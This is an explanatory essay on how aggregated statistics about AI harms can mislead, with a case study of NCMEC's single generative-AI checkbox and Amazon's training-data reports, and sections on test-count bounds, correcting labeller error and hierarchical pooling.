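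Simpson made a similar point in a 1951 paper by telling two stories about one table of numbers. In the first, the table compares a medical treatment with no treatment, for men and for women. An analyst should look at each sex separately, because the treatment's benefit disappears when the sexes are combined. In the second, the same numbers describe a pack of playing cards that a baby has dirtied. The baby prefers red cards and court cards, so these are more often dirty. Separating clean cards from dirty ones produces a link between a card's colour and whether it is a court card, although the full pack has none. As Keiding and Clayton put it, an analyst can separate results by a cause but not by an effect. The company's referrals changed the mix, so holding the mix constant would remove part of their benefit. An outsider therefore needs to know why the shares changed, as well as by how much.

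### What an outsider can recover from a total

In the third example, the company publishes only the second year's overall rate of harmful answers, 2.55 per cent, and the share of conversations that were medical, 10 per cent. From these figures, the medical rate could be anywhere from zero, if none of the harmful answers were in medical conversations, to 2.55 ÷ 0.1 = 25.5 per cent, if all of them were.

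Researchers who study voting have the same problem, because they know how each district voted and who lives there but not how each group voted. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, give the general limits, which Duncan and Davis published in 1953. For a category with share w and an unknown rate r:

max(0, (R − (1 − w))/w) ≤ r ≤ min(1, R/w)

The lower limit is above zero only if there are more harmful answers than conversations in all the other categories combined. This almost never happens with rare harms, so the lower limit is nearly always zero. The upper limit is higher for smaller categories. For general conversations, which make up 90 per cent of the total, it is 2.8 per cent. For a category whose share is no larger than the overall rate of harmful answers, it is 100 per cent, so the total provides no information about that category.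 Totals are therefore least informative about uncommon uses, even if those uses are the most dangerous.

Comparing two years doesn't help much. In the first year, the overall rate was 5.5 per cent and the medical share was 50 per cent, so the medical rate could have been anywhere from zero to 11 per cent. The medical rate actually rose from 10 to 12 per cent, but the published figures would also fit a fall from 11 per cent to zero.

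Further analysis of the same figures cannot narrow the range. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) describes limits of this kind as "sharp absent additional information", meaning that every value inside them is consistent with the data. Jiang and colleagues narrowed them by assuming, roughly, that a group's voting behaviour changes in a straight line as its share of a district changes. In the data sets that passed their checks, the range shrank by about 45 per cent on average and still contained the true value more than 97 per cent of the time. But their data sets had over 5,000 districts on average, while a company that publishes one total a year provides the equivalent of a single district. The company could publish totals for thousands of small groups of users, but publishing the medical rate would be much easier.

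Rates of unsafe answers can differ widely between categories. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) tested language models on harmful requests and found that one model gave unsafe answers to 1.2 per cent of prompts about child safety and 15.6 per cent of those about sexual content. A reader who assumed that each category's rate was close to the overall average would be badly wrong about at least one of them.

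### Why severity weights don't restore the categories

The earlier formula for risk allows for unequal harms by multiplying each one by its severity before adding them. Some police forces do the same with the Cambridge Crime Harm Index. *Effects of One-a-Day Foot Patrols on Hot Spots of Serious Violence* explains that the index weights each crime by the number of days in prison that sentencing guidelines set as the starting point for a first-time offender. A murder then counts for far more than a shoplifting, which is clearly better than counting each as one crime.

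An analyst can weight different harms only if they were counted separately. If a reporting form has a single checkbox for everything involving AI, it records severe and mild cases the same way, and no choice of weights can separate them later.

A weighted count is still a single total, so different mixes of harm can produce the same figure. If a severe event counts as 100 mild ones, the 2,450 in the first table could come from 450 mild events and 20 severe ones, or from 2,450 mild events and no severe ones. A reader who also had the unweighted total of 470 could solve for both counts, because there would be two equations and two unknowns. With the 13 harm categories of the MIT AI Incident Tracker, the reader would need 13 totals, each with a different set of weights, so publishing the 13 counts would be simpler.

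People also disagree about the weights. *Linkage of the Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children* lists the harm scores that one English police force uses, including 100 for murder, 30 for manslaughter and 2.9 for rape. On that scale one murder counts as much as about 34 rapes, and many people would reject that comparison. Researchers have proposed other crime indexes based on court records or surveys of victims.

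AI harms have no equivalent of sentencing guidelines. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) argues that numerical severity scores for AI incidents are often arbitrary or inconsistent, and favors ranking harms by severity without assigning exact values. This avoids false precision, but a ranking shows only which harms are worse, not by how much, so it can't be used to judge whether 450 fewer mild events make up for ten more severe ones.

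Weights are most useful when a company publishes them alongside the separate counts, so that readers can substitute their own. If every category has improved and exposure is the same, readers will agree on the direction of change whatever weights they use.

### A safeguard's effect on a single harm

Drug trials provide much of the evidence on the effects of judging a protective measure by an outcome that combines several harms. Many trials use a composite endpoint, which counts a patient as having had an event if any of several outcomes occurs, such as death, a heart attack or a hospital admission.

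*Understanding the Use of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (McCoy, 2018) describes a trial of steroids for patients with a severe lung disease. The trial counted death, needing a breathing tube, returning to hospital and needing more drug treatment together as "treatment failure". After 30 days, treatment had failed for 33 per cent of patients on placebo and 23 per cent on steroids. Most of that difference came from the need for more drug treatment. After six months, 11 of 111 placebo patients and 13 of 160 steroid patients had died, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

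In another trial, the blood pressure drug losartan reduced the combined rate of death, heart attack and stroke more than an older drug did. Only the reduction in strokes was statistically significant on its own. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) limited the claim on the drug's label to stroke, which it could do only because the trial had recorded the three outcomes separately.

*Sample size requirement in trials that use the composite endpoint* reviewed 63 heart trials and found that the least clinically important outcome, procedures to reopen blocked arteries, had both the most events and the largest apparent benefit.

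A merged result can also understate the effect on the worst outcome. *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials* (Bellos, Marinaki and Benetou, 2026) compared composite outcomes with their most serious components in eight trials. It used hazard ratios, which divide the rate of events in treated patients by the rate in untreated ones, so a ratio below 1 favours the treatment.

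| Trial | Composite outcome | Cardiovascular death |
|---|---|---|
| EMPA-KIDNEY | 0.72 (0.64 to 0.82) | 0.84 (0.60 to 1.19) |
| DAPA-CKD | 0.61 (0.51 to 0.72) | 0.81 (0.58 to 1.12) |
| FLOW | 0.76 (0.66 to 0.88) | 0.71 (0.56 to 0.89) |

The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals. In EMPA-KIDNEY, the composite clearly improved, but the data on cardiovascular deaths were compatible with anything from a 40 per cent fall to a 19 per cent rise. In FLOW, the drug seems to have reduced deaths slightly more than the composite. A doctor who saw only the middle column would have ranked DAPA-CKD's drug first and could not have known that the evidence on deaths was stronger for FLOW's drug. Bellos and colleagues found that the number of components made little difference to how well a composite matched the serious outcome. The frequency of the serious outcome mattered more.

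Counting rules can leave out serious harms altogether. Many clinical trials count only each patient's first event. According to *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, this rule excluded 148 cardiovascular deaths (32 per cent of the total) from the main analysis of the heart failure trial EMPEROR-Preserved, because the patients had already been counted when they were hospitalised for heart failure. An AI incident log would have the same gap if a user lost money on a chatbot's advice and later attempted suicide, but the log recorded only the financial loss.

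A comparison group can still mislead an analyst who looks only at totals. *Compositional difference-in-differences* (2025) gives the example of a mostly Republican state that introduces early voting. In the comparison state, total turnout stays flat, but Republican votes fall while Democratic votes rise. If the same trends applied in the mostly Republican state, its turnout would have fallen without the policy. An analyst who assumed it would have stayed flat would underestimate the effect of early voting. A company could make the same mistake if it tested a safeguard on mostly medical users and compared them with mostly general users while the two kinds of harm were already moving in different directions.

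### When merging does no damage

McCoy suggests relying on a composite outcome only if its components matter about equally to patients, occur about equally often and respond similarly to the treatment. The corresponding conditions for a combined harm rate are that the harms are similarly severe, their shares of exposure stay fixed and their rates move together.

If a safeguard cuts every rate by 30 per cent and the shares stay the same, the overall rate falls by 30 per cent too, so a reader can apply the overall figure to each harm, whatever its severity. CREDENCE, a kidney trial in the study by Bellos and colleagues, came close to this, with hazard ratios of 0.70 for the composite and 0.68 for kidney failure alone. If two harms are about equally severe and exposure doesn't change, a total is a fair measure of overall harm even when their rates move in opposite directions. A bank could therefore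 count two kinds of ten-dollar billing error together, although the total wouldn't show which error had become rarer.

Checking whether these conditions hold requires separate figures for each harm, and a new safeguard can stop them from holding. McCoy asks whether there is a biological reason to expect a drug to affect all the components alike. The equivalent question for AI is whether a safeguard acts on something the harms have in common. Making a chatbot admit when it is unsure might reduce both bad medical advice and bad financial advice, but there is no obvious reason why a filter for messages about self-harm would reduce either.

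### The case for a single score

One number for all harms is useful because a regulator has to allow a product or refuse it, and a customer usually has to pick one model. If one model is better on seven harms and another is better on six, a list of results doesn't settle the choice. The OECD cites a handbook for the view that composite indexes are much easier to interpret than a common trend across many separate indicators. Merging categories also gives researchers more events to compare, which helps when some categories have only a handful.

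A company that tests many categories of harm can also choose which results to advertise. Suppose nothing has changed in any of 20 independent categories, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing an improvement. The chance of at least one false improvement is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The FDA warns drug companies about this problem in its guidance. A single test on a composite measure avoids it, according to *FDA explains how to use secondary endpoints in clinical trials*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

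But a company can also choose what goes into its score. *Yuvion LLM* (2026) gives two averages for one safety test, one with and one without the category for spam and flooding. The developers published both and advised readers to look at the detailed results, but a less open company could publish only the more flattering average. An OECD paper, *Composite indicators of country performance*, warns that composites can be "misleading and easily manipulated". Fixing the list of categories in advance, reporting all of them and correcting for the number of tests would prevent selective reporting without merging the categories.

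A single score can also lead a customer to the wrong product. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that 29.5 per cent of pairs of language models ranked in the opposite order on science questions and on questions about art and sports. That study measured ability rather than safety, but the safest model for a school could likewise differ from the safest one for a bank. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), which compared the safety of Norwegian-language models, treats overall scores and breakdowns as complementary, because the overall score shows which model is safer on average and the breakdown shows which risks account for its lead.

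Regulators can reach one decision without relying on one score. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to evaluate AI advice to operators of industrial plants, with checks including whether the evidence is valid, whether the system has the authority to recommend an action and whether the physical consequences are acceptable. A recommendation that fails any check gets no score, so a strong result elsewhere can't compensate. Those that pass get a weighted score, which helps users choose among them. Misra and colleagues say their weights are not universal and advise evaluators to publish all the separate results and test other plausible weights.

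A regulator could set a limit for each severe harm and use a combined score only to rank the products that meet every limit. But a product just over one limit would fail even if it were much safer in other respects, so the choice of limits would matter a great deal. The company would also have to report a separate rate for each harm that had a limit.

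## What happened when one checkbox covered every AI-linked child abuse report?

The US form for reporting child sexual abuse online has had a single checkbox for generative AI, and the public badly misread the resulting total for six months. The form belongs to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that Congress established to collect tips and pass them to the police. US internet companies must report any child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they become aware of to its CyberTipline, which received 21.3 million reports in 2025. NCMEC began counting AI-linked reports in January 2023.

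### How the count grew

| Period | AI-linked reports |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 |
| 2024 | 67,000 |
| First half of 2025 | 485,000, later given as 440,419 |
| All of 2025, as published in March 2026 | 1.5 million |
| All of 2025, as published later | More than 400,000 |

The New York Times published the figure of 485,000 in July 2025, under a headline about AI-generated images "flooding the internet". A day later it added a correction saying that the total also included attempts to create such material (quoted in Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*). In September, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025) gave the lower figure for the same six months without breaking it down, compared it with 6,835 a year earlier and called the increase alarming.

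Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports, OpenAI 75,000, and everyone else about 30,000. A reader could easily have concluded that Amazon's AI products were producing abuse images on a huge scale. The press release for a Senate bill cited the newspaper article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

### What the box covered

Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, explains why the total could not support that conclusion. She is a researcher at Stanford who had interviewed staff at NCMEC and at technology companies for a study published in May 2025. NCMEC told her team that the meaning of a ticked box was ambiguous. In her letter, she lists several things it could stand for, including:

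- known abuse material that a company found in data it had collected to train an AI model
- new material that someone had made with AI
- text prompts asking an AI system for such material
- attempts to upload existing material as part of a prompt.

Only the second of these necessarily involves an AI-generated image. Training-data reports show how much abuse material is on the web pages a company copied, and may involve no AI output. Reports of prompts and uploads show what users tried to do, but the system may have refused every time. A company that got better at catching such attempts would have raised the national count.

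NCMEC's technical documentation defined the checkbox more narrowly, as a label for files believed to contain AI-generated content. Companies could explain what they meant in a free-text field, but they did not have to.

Companies also did not apply the label to most of the material it was designed for. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, its staff classified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while companies labelled just over 11,000.

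That second number is hard to reconcile with Pfefferkorn's account, in which Amazon ticked the box 380,000 times in six months. Amazon's reports did not include the files, so there may have been no file to label. NCMEC could have counted the reports as AI-linked because they came from an account called Amazon AI Services, which Amazon created for its training-data scans. NCMEC's published figures don't show what rule it used.

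### Amazon's reports

In a January 2026 Bloomberg investigation, which NDTV Profit also carried, an Amazon spokesperson said that none of the company's reports concerned AI-generated material. Nearly all came from an automatic scan that compared training data with a database of known images of real victims. The spokesperson said Amazon deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced many false positives.

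Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC the same day. At that point she took all 380,000 reports to be known abuse material, and only added the problem of false positives in an update a day or so later. The full extent is clear from a letter that Amazon (2026) sent in April to Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee and who released the companies' replies to his questions in June. Amazon had reviewed its 2025 training-data reports by hand, with these results:

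| | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Filed from training-data scans | 1,098,047 | 100% |
| Confirmed as CSAM | 4,376 | 0.40% |
| False positives, retracted | 1,093,671 | 99.60% |

If the same rate applied to the first half of the year, about 1,500 of the 380,000 reports were genuine. Within a year, the public had heard that the reports were about AI-generated images, then that they were about known images of real victims, and finally that almost all of them were mistakes.

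The last version depends on Amazon's own review. NCMEC could not repeat that review from the original reports, which contained neither the files nor their hashes, the digital fingerprints used for matching. Amazon has since given NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed cases where it had them, but errors are more likely to matter among the retracted cases. If Amazon wrongly retracted 1 per cent of those, it missed almost 11,000 genuine cases, more than twice as many as it confirmed. Outsiders could check for such errors by examining a random sample of the retractions.

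### What was left without Amazon

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (31 March 2026) gave the first full breakdown of the other reports. An early version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* had the same figures, but a later version changed one of them. Every figure is given as a minimum, such as "more than 12,000".

| Type of report in 2025, excluding Amazon AI Services | March 2026 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
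| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file using AI, without a text prompt | 145,000 | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| AI involved, but unclear how | 133,000 | 200,000 |
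| Sum of the rows | 330,000 | 397,000 |

Subtracting Amazon's 1.1 million reports from the total of 1.5 million leaves about 400,000, but the rows in the March version added up to roughly 70,000 less. The later version has 67,000 more reports in the unclear group, which closes nearly all of the gap, and rounding could account for the rest. NCMEC seems to have put the missing reports there, although it did not explain the change. The later version also gives the 2025 total as "more than 400,000" and no longer mentions Amazon. The 1.5 million total and the later one therefore describe the same year, but the later one leaves out Amazon's training-data reports.

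The lower total, more than 400,000 reports, was still in use in November 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) reports that Childlight, a child safety institute, compared it with the 4,700 reports of 2023 and calculated a rise of more than 8,400 per cent. Childlight cautioned that reporting practices can make it look as if there has been a surge. It also mentioned Amazon's 1.1 million reports elsewhere, but did not say whether the 400,000 included them.

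Removing Amazon's reports from the 2025 total but not the 2024 total makes the comparison uneven. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If NCMEC counted all of them as AI-linked, they made up 46 per cent of that year's 67,000 AI-linked reports, and other sources filed about 36,000. In that case, reports from other sources rose about elevenfold in 2025, rather than the sixfold rise calculated from the full 2024 total. The 2023 figure should not have this problem, because Amazon set up its reporting channel in 2024.

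Either way, the number of reports grew a great deal, but the amount of AI-generated material they involved is much less certain. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* adds together the rows for 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000 reports, and describes the resulting 182,000 as reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made CSAM. *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* (Brooks, 2026), a Google announcement, shortens this to reports "involving AI-generated content".

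That description is certainly right for only 7,000 of them. The attempts may have failed, and the largest row covers both altering a file, which creates something new, and "engaging" with one, which may not. If every attempt succeeded, and every report in the largest row and the unclear group involved new material, the number would be about 382,000. The true number could be anywhere between the two, so NCMEC's new categories leave much of the original question open.

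The first correction was also inaccurate, because it understated the number of AI-related reports from sources other than Amazon. In January an NCMEC official told Bloomberg that these reports had arrived in "really, really small volumes". Pfefferkorn concluded that there were very few reports of AI-generated CSAM and called this good news. Two months later NCMEC published a total that implied about 400,000 reports from other sources. An official had also said that other companies filed only "a handful" of training-data reports, but the breakdown lists more than 12,000.

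### The argument over the form

Pfefferkorn argues that NCMEC has to change the form, whatever Amazon does. NCMEC designs the form and had known since at least her February 2025 interviews that companies used the checkbox in different ways. The free-text field was a poor remedy because a company filing hundreds of thousands of automated reports may well leave it empty. If the form had offered separate options for AI's role in each case, Amazon could have made clear from the start that it was reporting training data. Lawmakers would then have better understood the size of the problem and the resources NCMEC needed, and customers would have had less reason to think Amazon's models were unsafe.

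She also criticises Amazon, which could have explained the entire batch by sending NCMEC a few sentences about the scan and its threshold. She asks whether NCMEC questioned the company when its reports rose from about 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000.

NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of modernising its reporting systems over several years, partly to allow "more granular and clearer reporting". But it stressed that companies decide almost entirely what to include, and that even a well-designed form can't make up for information they withhold. NCMEC believed Amazon had chosen not to give details, while Amazon maintained that it didn't have them because the data came from outside sources. Amazon also said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would not contain enough information to act on, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume'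 of CSAM in its AI training data*.

In March 2026, the form still had only one yes-or-no field for generative AI, attached to individual files, as shown in Boostport's *cybertipline* (2026), a software package generated from the form's technical specification. The specification had separate labels for reports involving sextortion, contact between minors, and sadistic exploitation, so NCMEC was already making finer distinctions for other harms.

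In August, NCMEC updated Grassley on eight companies' reporting. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) summarizes the update. It describes many changes the companies had made, such as Snapchat's use of new labels, but mentions no new AI options on the form.

Childlight has proposed different categories, based on how an image was made: fully synthetic images, altered images of identifiable children, and mixtures of real and synthetic material. These would help investigators decide whether a real child is in danger. They would not have helped with Amazon's reports, since unaltered photographs from training data don't fit any of the three. A form could include both Childlight's categories and Pfefferkorn's, which sort reports by what AI had to do with the case.

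Companies' labelling is changing even without a new form. Google announced that a new automatic system tagged about 50,000 files as likely AI-generated in 30 days, over four times as many as all companies had labelled in the previous three years. So the number of labelled files could jump in 2026 even if the amount of AI-generated material stays the same.

### What finer categories would have cured

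Separate categories would have prevented the original misreading. The table shows estimates of what NCMEC could have published for 2025 if it had put training-data reports in their own category, with and without human review of Amazon's matches.

| | Training-data reports | Other AI-linked reports |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 1.5 million, not separated | 1.5 million, not separated |
| Separate categories | 1.11 million | 385,000 |
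| Separate categories and human review | 16,000 | 385,000 |

In the second row, nobody would mistake Amazon's reports for the output of its models. But the training-data figure would still be about 70 times too high, because most of the reports would be false, even though they would be in the right category.

That error came from the detection threshold. A matching tool that accepts only very close matches will miss altered copies of known images, while a looser one finds more of them but also flags innocent pictures. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If that means at least two billion, the tool wrongly flagged at most about one in 1,800. Genuine matches were so rare that even this low error rate produced 250 false matches for each genuine one.

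A loose threshold makes sense for cleaning training data, since a company loses little by discarding an innocent picture. Amazon used the same threshold to decide what to report, but every false match it reports adds to NCMEC's workload. It now has people check matches from the public web before it files a report. More categories on the form would not have made the tool more accurate.

They also would not have made the reports useful to the police. NCMEC told Grassley that none of Amazon AI Services' 2025 reports were actionable, according to The Washington Times (2026). Boostport's copy of the specification already had fields for a file's name, hash and original web address, and for whether anyone at the company had viewed it. Amazon said in January that it lacked the necessary data. By April it had supplied web addresses for confirmed cases where available, and by August its new reports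 included addresses and the files themselves, so at least some of the missing information was evidently obtainable.

The lack of detail also affects the statistics. NCMEC could not tell how AI was involved in about half of the 400,000 reports from other sources, so those reports are in the unclear group. New checkboxes would shrink that group only if companies filled them in. NCMEC could require an answer and include a "not known" option, which would at least separate companies that don't know AI's role from those that haven't said.

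## How finely can harms be divided before the numbers say too little?

More options on NCMEC's form would have prevented the first misreading of its AI total. But adding categories leaves less evidence in each one. A developer with 1,200 test results can put a fairly tight limit on its model's overall failure rate, but only a loose one on the rate in each of 12 categories. Labelling mistakes also distort small categories more.

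### What a clean test result rules out

If a developer runs n independent tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate, p, could still be above zero, because the chance of passing every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of passing all of 100 tests.

The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

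(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model fails on none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57 per cent, or about one failure in 174 prompts.

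The table shows what happens when a developer divides its tests equally among 12 categories and sees no failures.

| What the developer wants to bound | Tests per category | Total tests | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overall rate | 100 | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| Each category's rate, taken alone | 100 | 1,200 | 3% |
| Every category's rate at once | 100 | 1,200 | 5.3% |
| Each category's rate, as tightly as the overall rate | 1,200 | 14,400 | 0.25% |

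The overall bound applies to the average failure rate across the 12 categories. A model that failed 3 per cent of the time in one category and never in the other 11 would have an overall rate of 0.25 per cent, so the 1,100 tests in the other categories do not tighten the bound for that category.

The third row corrects for multiple comparisons, the same problem that made a false improvement likely in the earlier example of 20 tests. If a model fails nearly 3 per cent of the time in all 12 categories, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one category will show no failures in 100 tests. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of error among the categories. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, give the resulting bound for M categories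 of n tests each as ln(M/0.05)/n. For 12 categories of 100 tests, that is approximately 5.5 per cent; the exact figure is 5.3 per cent. They call the method conservative and derive tighter bounds for some cases.

The correction itself loosens the bound fairly little. With 66 categories of 100 tests each, the joint bound would be only 6.9 per cent. Dividing harms more finely loosens the bounds mainly because each category gets fewer tests. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) lists 66 types of harm in 11 categories. If a developer spread 1,200 tests over all 66 types, each would get about 18, and finding no failures in those 18 would limit the type's failure rate only to about 15 per cent.

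A category can have a high upper bound just because it has had few tests. The bound for a category with 100 clean tests is 12 times as high as for one with 1,200, but that doesn't mean the category is 12 times as dangerous. Drug safety specialists also use the rule of three for subgroups such as age groups, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using it to assign frequencies to side effects can make some look more common than they are.

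### Why the real cost is often higher

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them is likely to refuse the rest. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between the model's responses to them. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 100 tests give about as much information as 53 independent ones, and a category's upper bound rises from 3 to nearly 6 per cent. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide.

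Showing that a safeguard has helped takes more tests than estimating an upper limit for a single rate. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each version of a model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent. Repeating that in 12 categories would take about 44,000 prompts per version.

For very rare harms, even a large test set may be too small. A developer would need almost 30,000 clean tests in a category to bring the upper bound on its failure rate down to one in 10,000, but the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. Kaur recommends that developers admit when clean results cannot establish safety in a category and rely on other evidence there.

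All of these calculations require the number of tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported failure rate of 0 per cent does not establish that there were no failures unless the developer also gives the denominator or the rounding rule. For example, four failures in 1,000 tests is 0 per cent when rounded to the nearest whole number.

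### Mild cases labelled as severe

If a labeller confuses mild and severe cases, their combined total is still right, but the separate counts are wrong. The rarer category usually suffers more. Suppose there are 10,000 mild cases and 20 severe ones, and the labeller gets 1 per cent of the mild cases wrong:

| | Labelled mild | Labelled severe |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 9,900 | 100 |
| Severe cases | 0 | 20 |

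The severe category now has 120 cases, but 100 of them are actually mild. This labeller is 99 per cent accurate, and so probably better than the reviewers in the MIT AI Incident Tracker's pilot, whose agreement on severity was only fair.

The errors also distort trends. If the true number of severe cases fell by half, the recorded number would drop only from 120 to 110. If mild cases fell by half and severe cases stayed the same, the recorded number of severe cases would drop to 70, and the company could wrongly report a 42 per cent fall in severe harm.

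### Correcting the count

The table above is a confusion matrix, which compares true categories with assigned labels. An analyst who knows a labeller's error rates can use them to estimate the true share of severe cases, θ. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Here p is the share of all cases labelled severe, now 120 out of 10,020. The sensitivity, q₁, is the share of severe cases labelled severe, which is 1 in the example. The specificity, q₀, is the share of mild cases labelled mild, which is 0.99. The formula gives a severe share of 0.2 per cent, or 20 cases, which is the correct number.

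In practice, analysts have to estimate the error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends doing so from a sample that people have also labelled. Suppose people check 1,000 mild cases. If they find ten errors, the corrected count is 20. If they find seven, it is about 50, and if they find 13, it is about minus 10. Chance could easily produce any of these results. The corrected count varies this much because the formula subtracts a large estimated error from a count that is only slightly larger.

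This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which measured how often language models recommended items that weren't in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, the estimate of specificity used only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

The correction also becomes less reliable as the labeller gets worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites work showing that the variance of the corrected figure grows as 1/J², where J is the denominator of the formula. Halving J roughly quadruples the variance, and the corrected figure can have a larger average squared error than the raw one. The paper also warns against using one set of error rates for several models. If an automatic judge misses more failures in a new model than in the old one, shared error rates could make the new model look safer than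 it is.

The correction allows for changes in how common the harm is. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that the correction's bias stayed close to zero when the share of positive cases changed. This is useful for tracking a harm that may be getting rarer, provided the labeller's error rates for each true category stay the same.

If a labeller flags no failures, no correction can recover the ones it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an automatic judge of AI agents that handle transactions. The judge flagged nothing in one part of the study, and its sensitivity was only around 20 per cent by one measure. If a judge with that sensitivity flags no failures in 100 tests, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 per cent for the rate of flagged failures, but the true failure rate could be as high as 15 per cent.

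The more harm categories an analyst uses, the more error rates they need to estimate. If each incident had a single label, the MIT tracker's 13 harm categories would require a 13-by-13 matrix with 156 separate rates. The rarest categories would have the fewest examples for estimating their rates.

It is often simpler to have people read every case labelled severe. In the example, reading 120 cases would remove all 100 false ones. Finding severe cases that the labeller has missed is harder. If there were 20 of them among 10,000 cases labelled mild, a random sample of 500 would contain one on average.

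### Borrowing strength from other categories

An analyst doesn't have to choose between a separate estimate for every category and one estimate for all of them. Hierarchical models offer a compromise called partial pooling, which moves each category's estimate towards the average. A simple version is:

Estimate = λ × (the category's own rate) + (1 − λ) × (the average rate)

λ = σ²/(σ² + v)

Here σ² is the variance of the true rates across categories, and v is the variance that chance adds to this category's measured rate. A category with few tests has a large v and a small λ, so its estimate depends mostly on the average.

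Suppose a model fails two of 100 tests in each of 11 categories and eight of 100 in the twelfth, up from two the year before. The average failure rate is 2.5 per cent. If the true rates typically differ from this average by about one percentage point, λ is 0.29, and the pooled estimate for the twelfth category is 4.1 per cent. The category's observed rate has quadrupled, but the pooled estimate is only about twice last year's rate. With 1,000 tests in each category and the same failure rates, the estimate would be 6.9 per cent.

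Analysts usually estimate σ² from the same data. The 11 similar categories make the true rates appear to vary little, which pulls the estimate for the twelfth even closer to the average.

The same problem arises in basket trials, which test one drug on several diseases that share a genetic mutation. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2024), in *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing*, explain that when one group differs from the others, pooling can move its estimate away from the truth. A drug that doesn't work for one cancer may then appear to work because it helps patients with the others. They reduce the problem, but don't eliminate it, by using a model that gives each group some prior probability, often 50 per cent, of being independent of the others.

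Partial pooling still often improves on separate estimates. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from repeated drug trials that partial pooling can predict subgroup results more accurately than standard methods. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) concludes that pooling is most likely to help when a group's own figure is noisy and the average fits the group well, and is likely to make the estimate worse when the group's figure is already precise or the average fits badly. But an analyst with little data on a category can't easily tell whether the average fits it.

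AI researchers have begun to use these hierarchical models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for them developed at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. A later study, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates in a test of AI agents, but that evaluators still rarely used them.

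Pooling related categories makes more sense than pooling everything. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) describes statistical models that follow a taxonomy's levels, so that the estimate for a rare type of fraud can draw mainly on data from other types of fraud rather than from self-harm. Even then, developers should publish each category's raw failure count and number of tests beside the pooled estimate. In the example above, a reader who saw eight failures in 100 tests would know to look more closely at the twelfth category.

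### What ends up in "other"

A catch-all category is another way to deal with small numbers. The VE-BASKET trial, which Daniells and colleagues describe, began with groups for six cancers and an "all other" group. The researchers closed three of the six groups because they had too few patients, and moved those patients into "all other". When enough patients with two other types of disease had accumulated there, the researchers could give each type its own group because they knew each patient's diagnosis.

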